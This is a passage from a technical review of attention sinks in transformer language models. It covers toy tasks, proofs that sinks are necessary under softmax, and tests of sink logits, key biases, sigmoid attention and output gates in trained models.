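The maximum length made little difference here, but leaving out the early positions removed most of the sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks help with short-range prediction. Apart from the sink, these heads attend mostly to nearby tokens, and the sink lets them ignore distant ones. A lack of training on the first token probably doesn't explain the missing sinks, since later tokens could still attend to it and shape its key and value.

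The two studies' results differ most clearly for short contexts, with almost no sinks at 128 tokens in one and 42% at 256 in the other. The amount of training may explain this. In the small models, sinks developed more slowly when the context was short, and training stopped after 5 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for the larger model. A short context may therefore only delay sinks, and training the small models for longer could test this.

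The models trained without early positions have few sinks, which is a problem for both explanations. Every prediction in these runs has at least about a thousand earlier tokens of context, so over-mixing should be at its worst, and heads should still often fail to find a match.

### From 60 million parameters to 7 billion

Several of the same changes have been made at both sizes, which gives some idea of how far the small models can be trusted.

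| Change | 60 million parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate halved | 18% → 11% | 46% → 32% |
| Learning rate doubled | 18% → 32% | 46% → 52% |
| No weight decay | 18% → 15% | 46% → 34% |
| Simpler feed-forward block (GeLU) | 18% → 15% | 46% → 69% |

The optimiser settings have effects in the same direction at both model sizes, but the effect of the feed-forward block's design differs between them. In the large model, a simpler block raised the sink rate by half without changing perplexity, whereas Gu and colleagues had concluded from the small models that the block's design hardly matters.

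Most of these runs also ended while sinks were still spreading. A larger, 1-billion-parameter model by Gu and colleagues reached 45%. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's training data to 200 billion tokens, it went from 46% to 63%. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens. A factor that seems to weaken sinks in a short run may only slow their spread, as leaving out BOS did in Peng and colleagues' models.

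Peng and colleagues' standard model had sink rates of 54%, 68% and 33% at learning rates of 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.0005, which is too irregular to be the effect of the learning rate alone. Differences of a few percentage points between single runs, such as those between most of the positional encodings, may therefore be due to chance. The results of the fixed-token experiments are much less likely to be, because the sink rate at the second position went to 69% while the first position lost its sinks entirely.

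## What toy tasks and proofs establish

Nobody knows in advance when a head in a language model should be dormant. In a toy task, the designer decides at which tokens the model needs information from earlier tokens, so researchers can check whether a small model develops a sink at exactly the tokens where it doesn't. Some of these tasks are also simple enough to allow proofs.

### The Bigram-Backcopy task

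Guo, Pai and colleagues designed Bigram-Backcopy for *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*. Each text starts with BOS and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, a generator picks the next one at random, according to how often pairs of characters occur in Shakespeare. The letters "t" and "e" and the space are triggers. After a trigger, the generator repeats the character that came before it. A text might begin like this:

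BOS r o **t** o u r **e** r

The "o" after "t" and the "r" after "e" are copies. All the other characters follow the pair statistics.

The best prediction after an ordinary character depends only on that character, so a feed-forward block can make it from stored pair statistics. Predicting what follows a trigger requires the character before the trigger, which only attention can supply.

Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one head and one feed-forward block. The head attended to the previous character at triggers and mostly to BOS everywhere else. BOS had the shortest value vector in the text. Setting the head's output to zero made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but did not affect predictions after other characters. The head is therefore active at triggers and dormant at ordinary characters, as prediction 1 requires. It also switches between these states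 from one position to the next, whereas the evidence for the Llama-2 code head compares whole types of text.

### How sink logits and sink values reinforce each other

The model had learned both parts of the task almost perfectly after 1,000 training steps. The logit of BOS nevertheless continued to rise, and its value vector continued to shrink, long after that. Guo and colleagues explain this with a reduced model, in which the feed-forward block already predicts perfectly after ordinary characters. Training changes only the sink's logit $z_s$ and its value $v_s$, and all other logits at ordinary characters are zero. If $n$ characters follow BOS, the head outputs

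$$y = \frac{e^{z_s} v_s + S}{e^{z_s} + n}, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j .$$

The model adds $y$ directly to its scores for the next character. These scores are already correct, so $y$ can only make them worse, unless it raises every score by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax output.

Suppose that $v_s$ is zero. For a large $z_s$, the output is then about $e^{-z_s} S$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the avoidable loss is about $\tfrac{c}{2} e^{-2z_s}$ for some constant $c$. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, the logit changes at the rate

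$$\frac{dz_s}{dt} = c\, e^{-2z_s}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e^{2z_s(t)} = e^{2z_s(0)} + 2ct, \qquad z_s(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \log t + \text{constant}.$$

The logit never stops growing, but its growth keeps slowing. Raising it by one unit requires about 7.4 times as much total training time, and the weight left on the other characters falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$.

If instead $z_s$ stays fixed and only the value can change, training brings it to

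$$v_s = k \mathbf{1} - e^{-z_s} S ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and $k$ is a constant. The first term raises all scores equally and is harmless. The second cancels what the other characters contribute, and it becomes tiny when the sink's logit is high. All that then remains of the random vector $v_s$ started from is its average entry. With 64 characters, that leaves a vector about one eighth as long.

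A smaller value thus makes weight on the sink more useful, and the more weight the sink gets, the smaller its value needs to be. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. They prove each effect while holding the other variable fixed. When both can change, every $z_s$ has a matching $v_s$ that minimizes the loss, so the reduced model can also reach the minimum without a strong sink. Models trained on the actual task did not settle on these solutions.

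### The same measurements in OLMo

To test whether the toy model predicts anything about real training, Guo and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo-7B up to step 449,000. They used a single input, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", and focused on layer 24, where both the first token and the period act as sinks.

| Prediction | Theory | Toy models | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sink's logit grows with the logarithm of training time | yes | yes | inconclusive |
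| The sink's value shrinks steadily | yes | yes | yes |
| Nearly all queries give the sink the same logit | yes | yes | yes |
| The length of the sink's hidden state grows linearly | inconclusive | yes | yes |

In OLMo, the sinks' share of attention rose quickly early in training and then stayed between 90% and 100%. Their values shrank mainly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits the theory's claim that a strong sink drains its own value. It is weaker evidence for the other half of the theory, because attention was already concentrating on the sinks before most of the drain occurred.

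The logit difference between the sink and the other tokens grew roughly logarithmically over the same 90,000 steps. Even the toy result is approximate, since growth sped up after step 10,000 and levelled off around step 100,000. The optimiser is one likely reason, because the factor of one half comes from gradient flow, but the models were trained with Adam. Adam scales each update by the recent size of the gradient, so small gradients can still produce sizeable steps.

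Adam also matters for massive activations. In three-layer toy models, the norm of BOS's hidden state grew linearly under Adam. When Guo and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent, the large hidden state disappeared but the sinks remained. This agrees with the later finding that language models can form sinks without massive activations.

The third prediction concerns what determines when a head goes dormant. Guo and colleagues appended 128 randomly chosen tokens, one at a time, to the test sentence and recorded the logits each new token gave to the earlier ones. The sinks' logits varied much less than those of other tokens, so the constant part of the sink's logit, as defined earlier, dominates the part that depends on the query. Such a head compares the content with a nearly fixed threshold, as it would under null retrieval. But the measurement covers one layer and one sentence, and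 randomly chosen tokens probably include few triggers for any given head.

### A task that requires a sink

Su and colleagues list this theory among accounts of how sinks develop during training, and no-op theory among accounts of why sinks must exist. In March 2026, Yuval Ran-Milo, who also led the study of GPT-2's sink, addressed that necessity in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*.

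Each sequence in Ran-Milo's task starts with a BOS token and has one trigger at a random later position. Each token is a vector. Its first three entries mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, and the remaining entries, of which there are at least two, hold random content, or zeros for BOS. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens up to and including the trigger, except BOS. At every other position it must output zero. The loss is the largest error at any position in any possible sequence.

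The theorem concerns a single softmax attention layer with one head. For any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if the layer's error is low enough, then in at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of texts, every non-trigger position gives at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention to BOS. The proof assumes that a layer with a tiny error often puts weight on ordinary tokens before the trigger, and derives a contradiction.

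1. **BOS has almost no value.** The first position can attend only to itself, so it outputs $V x_{\text{BOS}}$. The correct output is zero, so this vector is no longer than $\eta$.

2. **An ordinary token that receives weight has almost no value either.** Suppose that a position gives weight $\gamma$ to an ordinary token $x$. In a shorter text with only BOS, $x$ and the current token, $x$ receives at least as much weight, because removing keys can only raise the weights on those that remain. The output must still be zero, and the contributions of BOS and the current token are too small to cancel much. This gives $\lVert V x \rVert \le 4\eta/\gamma$.

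3. **Two such tokens differ in a single entry.** If ordinary tokens receive this much weight with some fixed probability, the randomness of the content guarantees two of them, $x$ and $x'$, that are identical except for one content entry, where they differ by a fixed amount.

4. **The layer cannot tell the two apart when it needs to.** Place each of them between BOS and the same trigger $t$. The correct outputs are $\tfrac12(x+t)$ and $\tfrac12(x'+t)$. But BOS, $x$ and $x'$ contribute almost nothing, so both actual outputs are close to multiples of $Vt$ and lie almost on one line. With at least two content entries, one can choose an entry in which $x$ and $x'$ differ that does not point along this line. The layer therefore misses part of the difference, however small $\eta$ was supposed to be.

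The proof needs one more step for positions after the trigger. When the trigger directly follows BOS, the layer has to output the trigger itself, so the trigger's value vector can't be short. Later positions must therefore give the trigger almost no attention weight. Moving the trigger to the end of the text then reduces the problem to the case already proved.

The argument is that an ordinary token's value vector must carry the token's content, because the head may have to retrieve it at a later trigger, so the same vector can't also be zero. When the head has to output zero, it must therefore keep its attention weight off ordinary tokens, and BOS is the only other place to put it.

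### Why only one of the analyses allows a weak sink

In the reduced version of Bigram-Backcopy, the sink's value can cancel the unwanted average. When $z_s = 0$, BOS receives no more weight than any other token, and the solution is $v_s = -S$ (plus a harmless constant), where $S$ is the sum of the other tokens' values. The head's output is still zero, but BOS's value vector is as large as that sum, which is the opposite of value drain.

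This works only because Guo and colleagues assume that each character's count in the context is the same at every position. If the context always contains two a's, one b and one c, a fixed value for BOS can offset them exactly. In a context with one a, two b's and one c, the same value leaves an error. Character counts vary in the actual task, and a high sink logit reduces this error whatever the counts are, which is probably why the trained models moved towards strong sinks.

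Ran-Milo's texts have random content, so no fixed vector can cancel their averages. The BOS value can't be used to cancel them either, because the first position has to output zero. Null retrieval is therefore better supported where a head's unwanted average is unpredictable. If the average is nearly the same in every text, the model can subtract a constant instead.

### Several layers, and attention without softmax

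For a stack of $D$ attention layers, Ran-Milo proves a weaker result. If the error is small enough, then in nearly all texts with the trigger at position 3 or later, at least one non-trigger position in at least one layer gives nearly all its attention to BOS. The proof needs only the second position, which can attend to BOS and itself. If that position gives itself at least $\varepsilon$ of its attention in every layer, at least $\varepsilon^D$ of the weight in its final output still comes from its own content, and the contradiction follows as before.

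This guarantee is much weaker than the word "sink" suggests. A model can satisfy it with strong attention from one position in one layer, which would hardly affect the sink rate. The guarantee also applies only when the error is small compared with $\varepsilon^D$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 32 layers, that is $10^{-32}$, far below the error of any trained model.

Ran-Milo's experiments used 16-token texts and trained each model until its largest error in a batch was below 0.01. A single-layer softmax model put almost all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position. In a two-layer model with two heads per layer, every head had a strong sink, but in a four-layer model with four heads per layer, a head in the last layer put almost none of its attention on BOS.

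The task needs no sink if attention weights do not have to sum to one. Ran-Milo replaces softmax with ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and divides the result by the number of tokens so far, not counting BOS. Some choice of parameters then gives a trigger a score of 1 with every token except BOS, and gives all other positions scores of 0. The trigger receives the exact average, every other position receives exactly zero, and BOS gets no attention.

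Trained ReLU models also solved the task without sinks. Guo and colleagues got the same result on Bigram-Backcopy, where a ReLU model learned both parts within 200 steps and the BOS logit did not rise. These results support prediction 5. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* reports a related effect in a language model with the Pythia-410M architecture. When a gate could shrink the attention output, attention to the first token stayed much lower throughout training.

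Softmax may not be the only cause. The Mamba language model architecture has no softmax attention, but one can still calculate how strongly each position draws on earlier ones. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token receives the largest share, and that this share grows with depth. But Ran-Milo cites earlier work as evidence that sinks do not appear in Mamba models.

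### Telling an empty sink from a broadcast

Both tasks require an empty output, so their sinks are empty, as expected. Fesser and colleagues ask how to recognise such a sink when the task is unknown. They contrast two rival readings of a sink, adaptive no-op and broadcast. In adaptive no-op, a head sends some queries to a sink with a value close to zero and does useful work for other queries. In broadcast, the sink delivers a substantial value to many positions.

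Each leaves a measurable signature. The bound behind prediction 2, which limits the length of a no-op sink's value, follows from splitting the output in two. If the sink has weight $1-\epsilon_i$ at position $i$, with $\epsilon_i \le \epsilon$, then

$$y_i = (1-\epsilon_i)\, v_s + r_i, \qquad \lVert r_i \rVert \le \epsilon V_{\max},$$

where $r_i$ is the contribution of all other tokens and $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value. An output no longer than $\delta$ therefore requires

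$$(1-\epsilon)\lVert v_s \rVert \le \lVert y_i - r_i \rVert \le \delta + \epsilon V_{\max} .$$

The bound is useful only for strong sinks. Suppose the output is at most 5% as long as $V_{\max}$. At a sink weight of 90%, the sink's value can be at most 17% as long as $V_{\max}$, and at 70% it can be up to half as long. At 50% the limit exceeds $V_{\max}$, so it rules out nothing. Many heads that pass the usual 30% sink-rate threshold could therefore produce a small output through cancellation, with a sink value of ordinary length.

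Broadcast produces an update of approximately rank one, because when the sink dominates every position's attention, each row of the output matrix is approximately a multiple of the same vector $v_s$. Neither this signature nor a sink value vector with a small norm shows whether the head is adaptive, since a head that is dormant on every input would also have a small sink value vector.

Fesser and colleagues tested the no-op hypothesis by intervening in a one-head model. For some tokens, attention had to add nothing to the residual stream, and for others it had to cancel the token's own vector. Every text began with the same special token, which the model could use. Tokens that needed no update put 99.3% of their attention on this first token, while the others put 1.2% there. Its value vector was about 1/125 as long as an ordinary token's.

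| Change to the trained model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Sink's value set to zero | 0.019 |
| Sink's value replaced with an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |
| Attention to the sink removed and the other weights rescaled | 0.144 |

Zeroing only the sink's value tests prediction 2 directly, which removing the whole head cannot do, and here it does no damage. Inserting an ordinary value does cause damage, which shows that the head would pass on whatever the sink contained. So in this model the sink contributes through its share of the softmax denominator rather than through its content.

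The researchers also varied a similar task in which the head had to copy some tokens and output zero for others. A sink formed fastest when about half the tokens required a zero output, and more slowly when 10% or 90% did. A sink also formed when the head only had to shrink its output for these tokens, and it was stronger when the output had to shrink more. A sink can therefore develop to reduce a head's output as well as to zero it. This supports the rescaling reading, so a sink with an empty value does not show that the head found nothing.

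In the broadcast task, every position had to add a rotated copy of one selected token. That token became the sink. Its value had an ordinary length and carried the content that the other positions needed. When Fesser and colleagues replaced this value in the second layer with the value of the token selected in another text, the outputs moved most of the way to the correct answer for that token.

Both signatures occur in DINOv2, an image model from Meta. Sinks in its early and middle layers have value vectors less than a fifth as long as ordinary ones, while many in deeper layers have value vectors of ordinary length and updates of rank close to one. Setting a broadcast sink's value vector to zero changed the model's final representations considerably, but replacing it with the sink's value vector from another image changed them much less. These sinks seem to add roughly the same vector whatever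 the image shows, much as a fixed bias would.

### What the proofs leave out

Ran-Milo's theorems cover attention layers without feed-forward blocks. Adding one makes a sink unnecessary in principle. Suppose that attention computes the average at every position and writes it to the residual stream, separately from the entry $\tau$ that is 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere. If no entry $y$ of the average can exceed $B$ in size, a feed-forward block can compute

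$$\text{ReLU}\big(y - B(1-\tau)\big) - \text{ReLU}\big(-y - B(1-\tau)\big),$$

which equals $y$ at the trigger and 0 everywhere else. The feed-forward block then does the switching off, and the head never has to rest. Training may still prefer a sink. The Bigram-Backcopy model had a feed-forward block and developed a sink anyway. But for a complete transformer, the evidence that sinks are needed comes from what training produces and not from a proof of necessity.

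The proof also depends on judging a layer by its worst error. Its key steps use texts of two or three tokens, where a single unwanted value makes up much of the output. But training minimises a language model's average loss, and the second and third positions account for only 0.1% of a 2,048-token text. At later positions, unrelated values mostly cancel when the head averages them, so a sink helps less.

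This could help explain why Sun, Canziani and colleagues found so few sinks when they left early positions out of the training loss. If sinks mainly prevent errors where the context is short, leaving those positions out removes much of the benefit of having sinks. No one has tested this explanation, and it works only if the values have little in common or the model can subtract what they share.

The theorems also don't explain why the sink is usually the first token. In Ran-Milo's task, BOS is the only token that is the same in every text and the only one that never enters the average, so the task determines the sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes the sink's position to the causal mask, as Xiao and colleagues do. Consistent with this, *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, which has no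 causal mask, the strongest sink is at the first position in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

In Bigram-Backcopy, Ran-Milo's task and the no-op tasks of Fesser and colleagues, the current token alone determines whether the head should act. The largest gap in this evidence is that the head never has to search for something that may be missing. The results show that heads learn to go dormant when the current token calls for no update, but the null-retrieval hypothesis also includes heads going dormant when a search fails. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B comes closer to a test of failed search, because it is activated by the token it attends to.

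Ran-Milo expects the proof to extend to tasks in which a query must extract one particular earlier token, and the central argument does seem to apply there. A token's value must be large enough to be useful when a query matches it, so a query that matches nothing must avoid putting attention weight on that token. A toy task could test this by requiring the model to retrieve an item that is present in only some of the texts, with the same query in all of them.

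## Models given an explicit way to attend to nothing

Toy tasks leave out the failed searches that occur with real text. A more direct test is to train language models whose heads have an explicit way to return nothing. The sink should then move to this new option (prediction 4), and it should disappear once attention weights no longer have to sum to one (prediction 5).

### Six designs

The table gives the output of one head at position $i$ under each design, where $C_i = \sum_{j \le i} \exp(z_{ij})$ is the total match with the tokens of the text.

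| Design | Output of the head | What training can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax plus one | $\sum_j \dfrac{\exp(z_{ij})}{1 + C_i}\, v_j$ | Nothing new |
| Sink logit | $\sum_j \dfrac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(s) + C_i}\, v_j$ | One number $s$ per head |
| Key bias with zero value | $\sum_j \dfrac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\exp(q_i \cdot k^*/\sqrt{d}) + C_i}\, v_j$ | One vector $k^*$ per head |
| Learned sink token | $\dfrac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})\, v_s + \sum_j \exp(z_{ij})\, v_j}{\exp(q_i \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}) + C_i}$ | The token's embedding, from which each layer computes a key and a value |
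| Sigmoid attention | $\sum_j \sigma(z_{ij})\, v_j$ | Nothing new |
| Output gate | $\sigma(W_g x_i) \odot y_i$ | A matrix $W_g$ per head |

The first three designs shorten the head's output exactly as a sink with an empty value would, but they differ in the threshold that $\log C_i$ has to exceed. Miller's softmax plus one fixes the threshold at 0 for every head. A sink logit lets each head learn its own threshold, and a key bias also lets it vary with the query. In all three designs, raising all the text's logits by the same amount makes the output larger, whereas it has no effect in ordinary softmax. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss models discard the sink logit's share of the weight before multiplying by the values and do not rescale the rest.

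Of the other designs, the learned sink token tests only prediction 4, and sigmoid attention tests only prediction 5. An output gate leaves the attention weights summing to one, then shrinks the result. Fu and colleagues trace such gates to a 2023 paper by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, whose title includes the phrase "helping attention heads do nothing".

### A key bias takes over the sink

Gu and colleagues added these options one at a time to their 60-million-parameter model.

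| Addition | Heads with a sink on the added entry | Heads with a sink on the first text token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 3.73 |
| Learned sink token | 74% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Key bias with a learned value | 73% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
| Key bias with a value of zero | 73% | 0% | 3.72 |
| Learned vector added to the head's output | – | 18% | 3.73 |

The sink moves completely to the added entry, as prediction 4 requires. This happens whether the entry's value is fixed at zero or learned, and the loss is the same in both cases. These models therefore gain nothing measurable from retrieving content at the sink.

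The last row is evidence against the view that a sink mainly supplies a bias. Adding a vector $v^*$ to the output gives each head a constant contribution without using any attention weight, yet about as many heads form a sink on the first token as without it. The comparison is imperfect because a sink's contribution, $a_s v_s$, varies with its attention weight, whereas $v^*$ is the same at every position.

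About four times as many heads use the key bias as used the first token in the original model. Either many heads would have benefited from a way to attend to nothing but did not learn one within 20,000 training steps, or heads learn to use a built-in one even when they would have done equally well without it. The nearly unchanged loss fits the second explanation better.

A key bias also removes the massive activations, which makes sense if their function is to turn an ordinary token into a fixed key. A learned sink token still develops them, because the network processes it like any other token and has to compute its key.

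### When the empty option is not empty

Gu and colleagues then fixed the bias's value at a nonzero vector. In one series of experiments the vector had a single nonzero entry, and in the other all its entries were equal.

| Length of the fixed value | One nonzero entry: sink on bias | One nonzero entry: sink on first token | Equal entries: sink on bias | Equal entries: sink on first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
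| 0 | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 0.1% | 70% | 2% |
| 5 | 44% | 4% | 28% | 6% |
| 20 | 2% | 26% | 0% | 11% |

As the bias's value vector gets longer, heads stop attending to the bias. Some return to the first token, whose value the model can still make small, and massive activations return too. The extra key is available in every run, so heads need an entry that is both easy to match and nearly empty. Of the experiments on predictions 4 and 5, this one bears most directly on what a sink is for, because it changes only how much attending to the bias adds to a head's output.

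A value of length 5 still attracts 44% of the heads in the first series. One reason may be that a long vector can have little effect. If all of its length lies in one of the head's 96 dimensions, the output matrix can zero out that dimension with little loss. Spreading the same length over all dimensions makes the vector harder to cancel, and heads do stop attending to that version sooner.

The loss stays between 3.71 and 3.73 throughout, even where only 11% of heads have a sink on either entry. Heads in a model of this size evidently tend to use an empty option when one is available, but the model performs almost as well when fewer heads do.

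### A fixed zero and a learned token

Xiao and colleagues had found that softmax plus one replaced the sink less completely. They trained three 160-million-parameter models for 143,000 steps using the Pythia-160M recipe, then ran the cache test on one book, with room for 1,024 entries in the cache. The table shows the perplexities.

| Model | Recent tokens only | 1 initial entry kept | 2 kept | 4 kept |
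|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Softmax plus one | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The model with a learned sink token needs only that token, while the model with softmax plus one needs several initial entries to perform as well.

The figure of 29,214 has two possible meanings. If the zero entry implied by the 1 added to the denominator counts as the first entry kept, then removing it causes the collapse, and the model relies on it heavily. In that case, the model's perplexity with the zero entry but no initial tokens is about 10% above its best. If the 1 stays in the denominator throughout, the collapse comes from losing the first real token, and the model depends on that token far more than an ordinary model does. Under either interpretation, the zero entry did not fully replace the initial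 tokens.

The problem may be that softmax plus one fixes the empty option's logit at 0. For that option to absorb 97% of the weight in a context of 1,000 irrelevant keys, each key needs a logit of about −10.4. The head's queries must therefore point away from every kind of content the head might ignore, and further away as the context grows. Learning to raise the logit of one token is probably easier.

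A learned sink token differs from the zero entry in two ways: its key can match the queries, and its value need not be zero. Gu and colleagues' key bias has a learned key but a zero value, and it still draws every sink away from the first token. So the learned key probably explains why the sink token worked and the zero entry didn't, more than the learned value does. However, the two studies used different model sizes and different tests, and each trained its models only once. Training a model with softmax plus one and a model with a key bias on the same data, then running the same cache test on both, would settle the question.

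### Attention weights that need not sum to one

Sigmoid attention scores each token by itself. A head can give every token a weight near zero, or give several tokens a weight near one at the same time. This makes the sink rate harder to define, so Gu and colleagues used the first token's share of the total,

$$\tilde{a}_{i1} = \frac{\sigma(z_{i1})}{\sum_{j \le i} \sigma(z_{ij})} .$$

By this measure, the small model's sink rate fell from 18% to 0.4%, and its loss fell from 3.73 to 3.70. Dividing the sigmoid scores by their sum during training as well raised the sink rate to 30%. Both runs use the same score function, so the normalisation causes the difference, consistent with prediction 5. Another positive score function without normalisation gave a sink rate of 0.8%.

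Normalisation matters less when weights can be negative. In one variant, small networks transformed the queries and keys before the comparison, which allowed negative scores. The model had a sink rate of only 0.2%, even though it used a form of normalisation. With negative weights, a head can cancel one value against another, so it doesn't need an empty value to attend to. That model predicted worse, with a loss of 3.85, so the result is weaker evidence of what a good model needs.

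In a billion-parameter model, sigmoid attention lowered the sink rate from 45% to 2.5%. The loss was 3.10, compared with 3.07 for softmax, so perplexity was about 3% higher. The model had no massive activations and remained stable during later fine-tuning. Like Ran-Milo's ReLU construction in the toy task, this result shows that a model can do without a sink when its heads have a direct way to attend to nothing.

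Besides letting heads abstain, sigmoid attention can make their outputs very large at the start of training. Scores are then near 0 and every token has a weight of about one half, so a head with 2,000 visible tokens outputs about 1,000 times the average value. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, attribute the known instability of sigmoid attention to such large early outputs. Softmax prevents them, which is partly why designers have mostly kept it and looked for other ways to let heads abstain.

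### Gates on the output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 gated variants, most of them in a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token. A gate on each head's output worked best. With it, the first token's average share of attention across layers fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in one layer fell from 83% to 4%.

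Each head needs its own gate. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that when all heads shared gate scores, the first token still received 30.1% of the attention, although the largest activations shrank. Heads in the same layer have different triggers, so a shared gate can't close one head while leaving another open. We would expect this result if heads that attend to the first token are retrieving nothing.

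The gated model also predicted better. Perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 after 400 billion training tokens, while extra feed-forward experts with twice as many parameters as the gate lowered it only to 5.96. This improvement doesn't show that sinks were harmful, because the gate also inserts a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices. Qiu and colleagues consider that step one of the two main reasons for the improvement.

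The gate depends on $x_i$, the state of the current token, which is set before the layer compares any keys. A sink's share depends on $\log C_i$, so a sink can shut a head down when a search fails. A gate can do that only if earlier layers have recorded in $x_i$ that the context contains no match. Since gates replace nearly all the attention to the first token, most of that attention probably didn't depend on the outcome of a search within the head. The current token seems to have determined it, as in the toy tasks. This supports the no-op part of null retrieval and weakens the part about failed lookups.

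### Heads still rest when the sink is gone

If a gate takes over the sink's function, heads in gated models should still be quiet much of the time. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* measured how much of the attention output's energy (its squared length) passes the gate in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. The share was 4.7% in the directions most closely associated with sinks and 4.4% in those least associated with them, which leaves roughly a fifth of the original length in each case. Larger weights in the output matrix could make up for some of this loss, so the figures don't directly give the share of dormant heads.

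Fu and colleagues compared how open each head is on average in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and the gated Qwen3-Next. They measured openness as $1 - a_s$ in the first two models and as the gate value in the third. In all three, some heads are consistently open and many are nearly closed, whether or not the first token serves as the sink.

In a 2-billion-parameter model that they trained, the same few heads were open on every dataset. This fits prediction 1 poorly, since a head whose trigger occurs in code or mathematics should open more on those texts. An average over a whole dataset can still hide a head that opens at rare tokens.

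Differences between heads appear early and abruptly in gated models but build up gradually under ordinary softmax. In Fu and colleagues' explanation, an ordinary model must shrink the first token's value vector before attending to that token can silence a head, while a gate can silence a head from the start of training. At 2 billion parameters, ordinary softmax still ended up only slightly behind, with an average benchmark accuracy of 45.5%, compared with 46.4% for a sink logit and 46.3% for a gate.

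Another experiment shows how much an ordinary model relies on the mechanism behind its sinks. Qiu and colleagues (2026) capped the activations in the residual stream while training models with 2 billion parameters. A cap of 100 made training diverge with ordinary attention, but with gated attention even a cap of 10 raised the loss only from 1.957 to 1.960. The cap affects all large activations, including some unrelated to sinks, but the gated model could train without those too. Qiu and colleagues conclude that ordinary models use these extreme values to rescale what their heads add, which a gate can do directly.

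*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* did not find that gates removed sinks in models with about a million parameters. However, sink strength in those models varied so much with the random seed that a real effect would have been hard to see.

In image models, adding a gate can change the kind of sink that forms. Fesser and colleagues trained a large vision transformer with and without gates and classified its sinks by their signatures. The gate lowered the number of no-op sinks per image from 0.25 to zero but raised the number of broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. A sink that remains in a gated model may therefore have a different function from the ones that disappeared. Registers, which are extra tokens in some image models, mostly change where sinks appear.

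### Sink logits and gates in released models

Several developers have adopted these designs, partly because the extreme values that accompany sinks make it hard to run a model at low numerical precision. Su and colleagues discuss this problem at length. The table shows how much attention the first token still receives.

| Model | Way to return nothing | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|---|
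| gpt-oss-20b | Sink logit | Strong in some middle layers, weak in others |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Sink logit | Can still be substantial |
| MiniMax's test model | Sink logit | Still the main sink in several heads |
| Qwen3-Next | Output gate | Weaker than in ungated models |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Output gate | Sinks form and fade between layers |
| Kimi K3 | Output gate in 24 of 93 layers; the other 69 use linear attention | Not reported |

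The entry for DeepSeek-V4, released in 2026, comes from Fu and colleagues. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that the sink logit allows a head's total attention to fall close to zero. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, the first token stayed dominant mainly in heads whose sink logit absorbed little weight. MiniMax left the sink logit out of its final design because of this finding and the added complexity.

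Published results on gpt-oss conflict. Qiu and colleagues' 2026 study reports that the sink logit removes both sinks and massive activations from real tokens, while *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds both on the first token of gpt-oss-20b. Qiu and colleagues average their attention maps over all layers, half of which attend only to a local window, so the average could hide sinks in individual layers. This averaging is unlikely to hide an activation in the thousands. A difference in how the test texts began might explain the conflicting activation results, given how much Mistral's sink depends on its BOS token.

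The first-token sink vanished completely in the small models, but not in any released model in the table. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that it persists because a sink logit has no value vector. If so, gpt-oss still uses the first token to add a constant vector to its heads' outputs, much as in the bias reading. But Gu and colleagues' key bias had no value vector either, and it entirely replaced the first token as the sink. Fu and colleagues also report that setting the first token's value vector to zero in models with ordinary attention barely reduces performance.

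The two designs also differ in that only the key bias responds to the query. A sink logit can replace the constant part of a real sink's score, but not the part that varies with the current token. A head that should retrieve information at some tokens and nothing at others may therefore still need a real token with a key. The success of gates, which depend only on the current token, supports this explanation. The evidence from OLMo is less favourable, since nearly all queries gave its sinks the same logit in the one layer that Guo and colleagues examined. Training a large model with a key bias instead of a sink logit would show which explanation is right.

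The sinks that remain in DeepSeek-V4 are unusual for another reason. Its attention layers use the same vector as both key and value, and they normalise this vector just before computing attention. The value of a first token that matches many queries can therefore hardly be close to zero, unless the learned gains shrink it. Attention to that token should usually add a vector of ordinary length to the head's output. The output matrix may discard that vector, making the sink a no-op. If it doesn't, these heads are adding something at every position where they appear inactive. Measuring the first token's contribution after the output matrix would show which is the case.

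## Tests of whether sinks limit mixing between tokens

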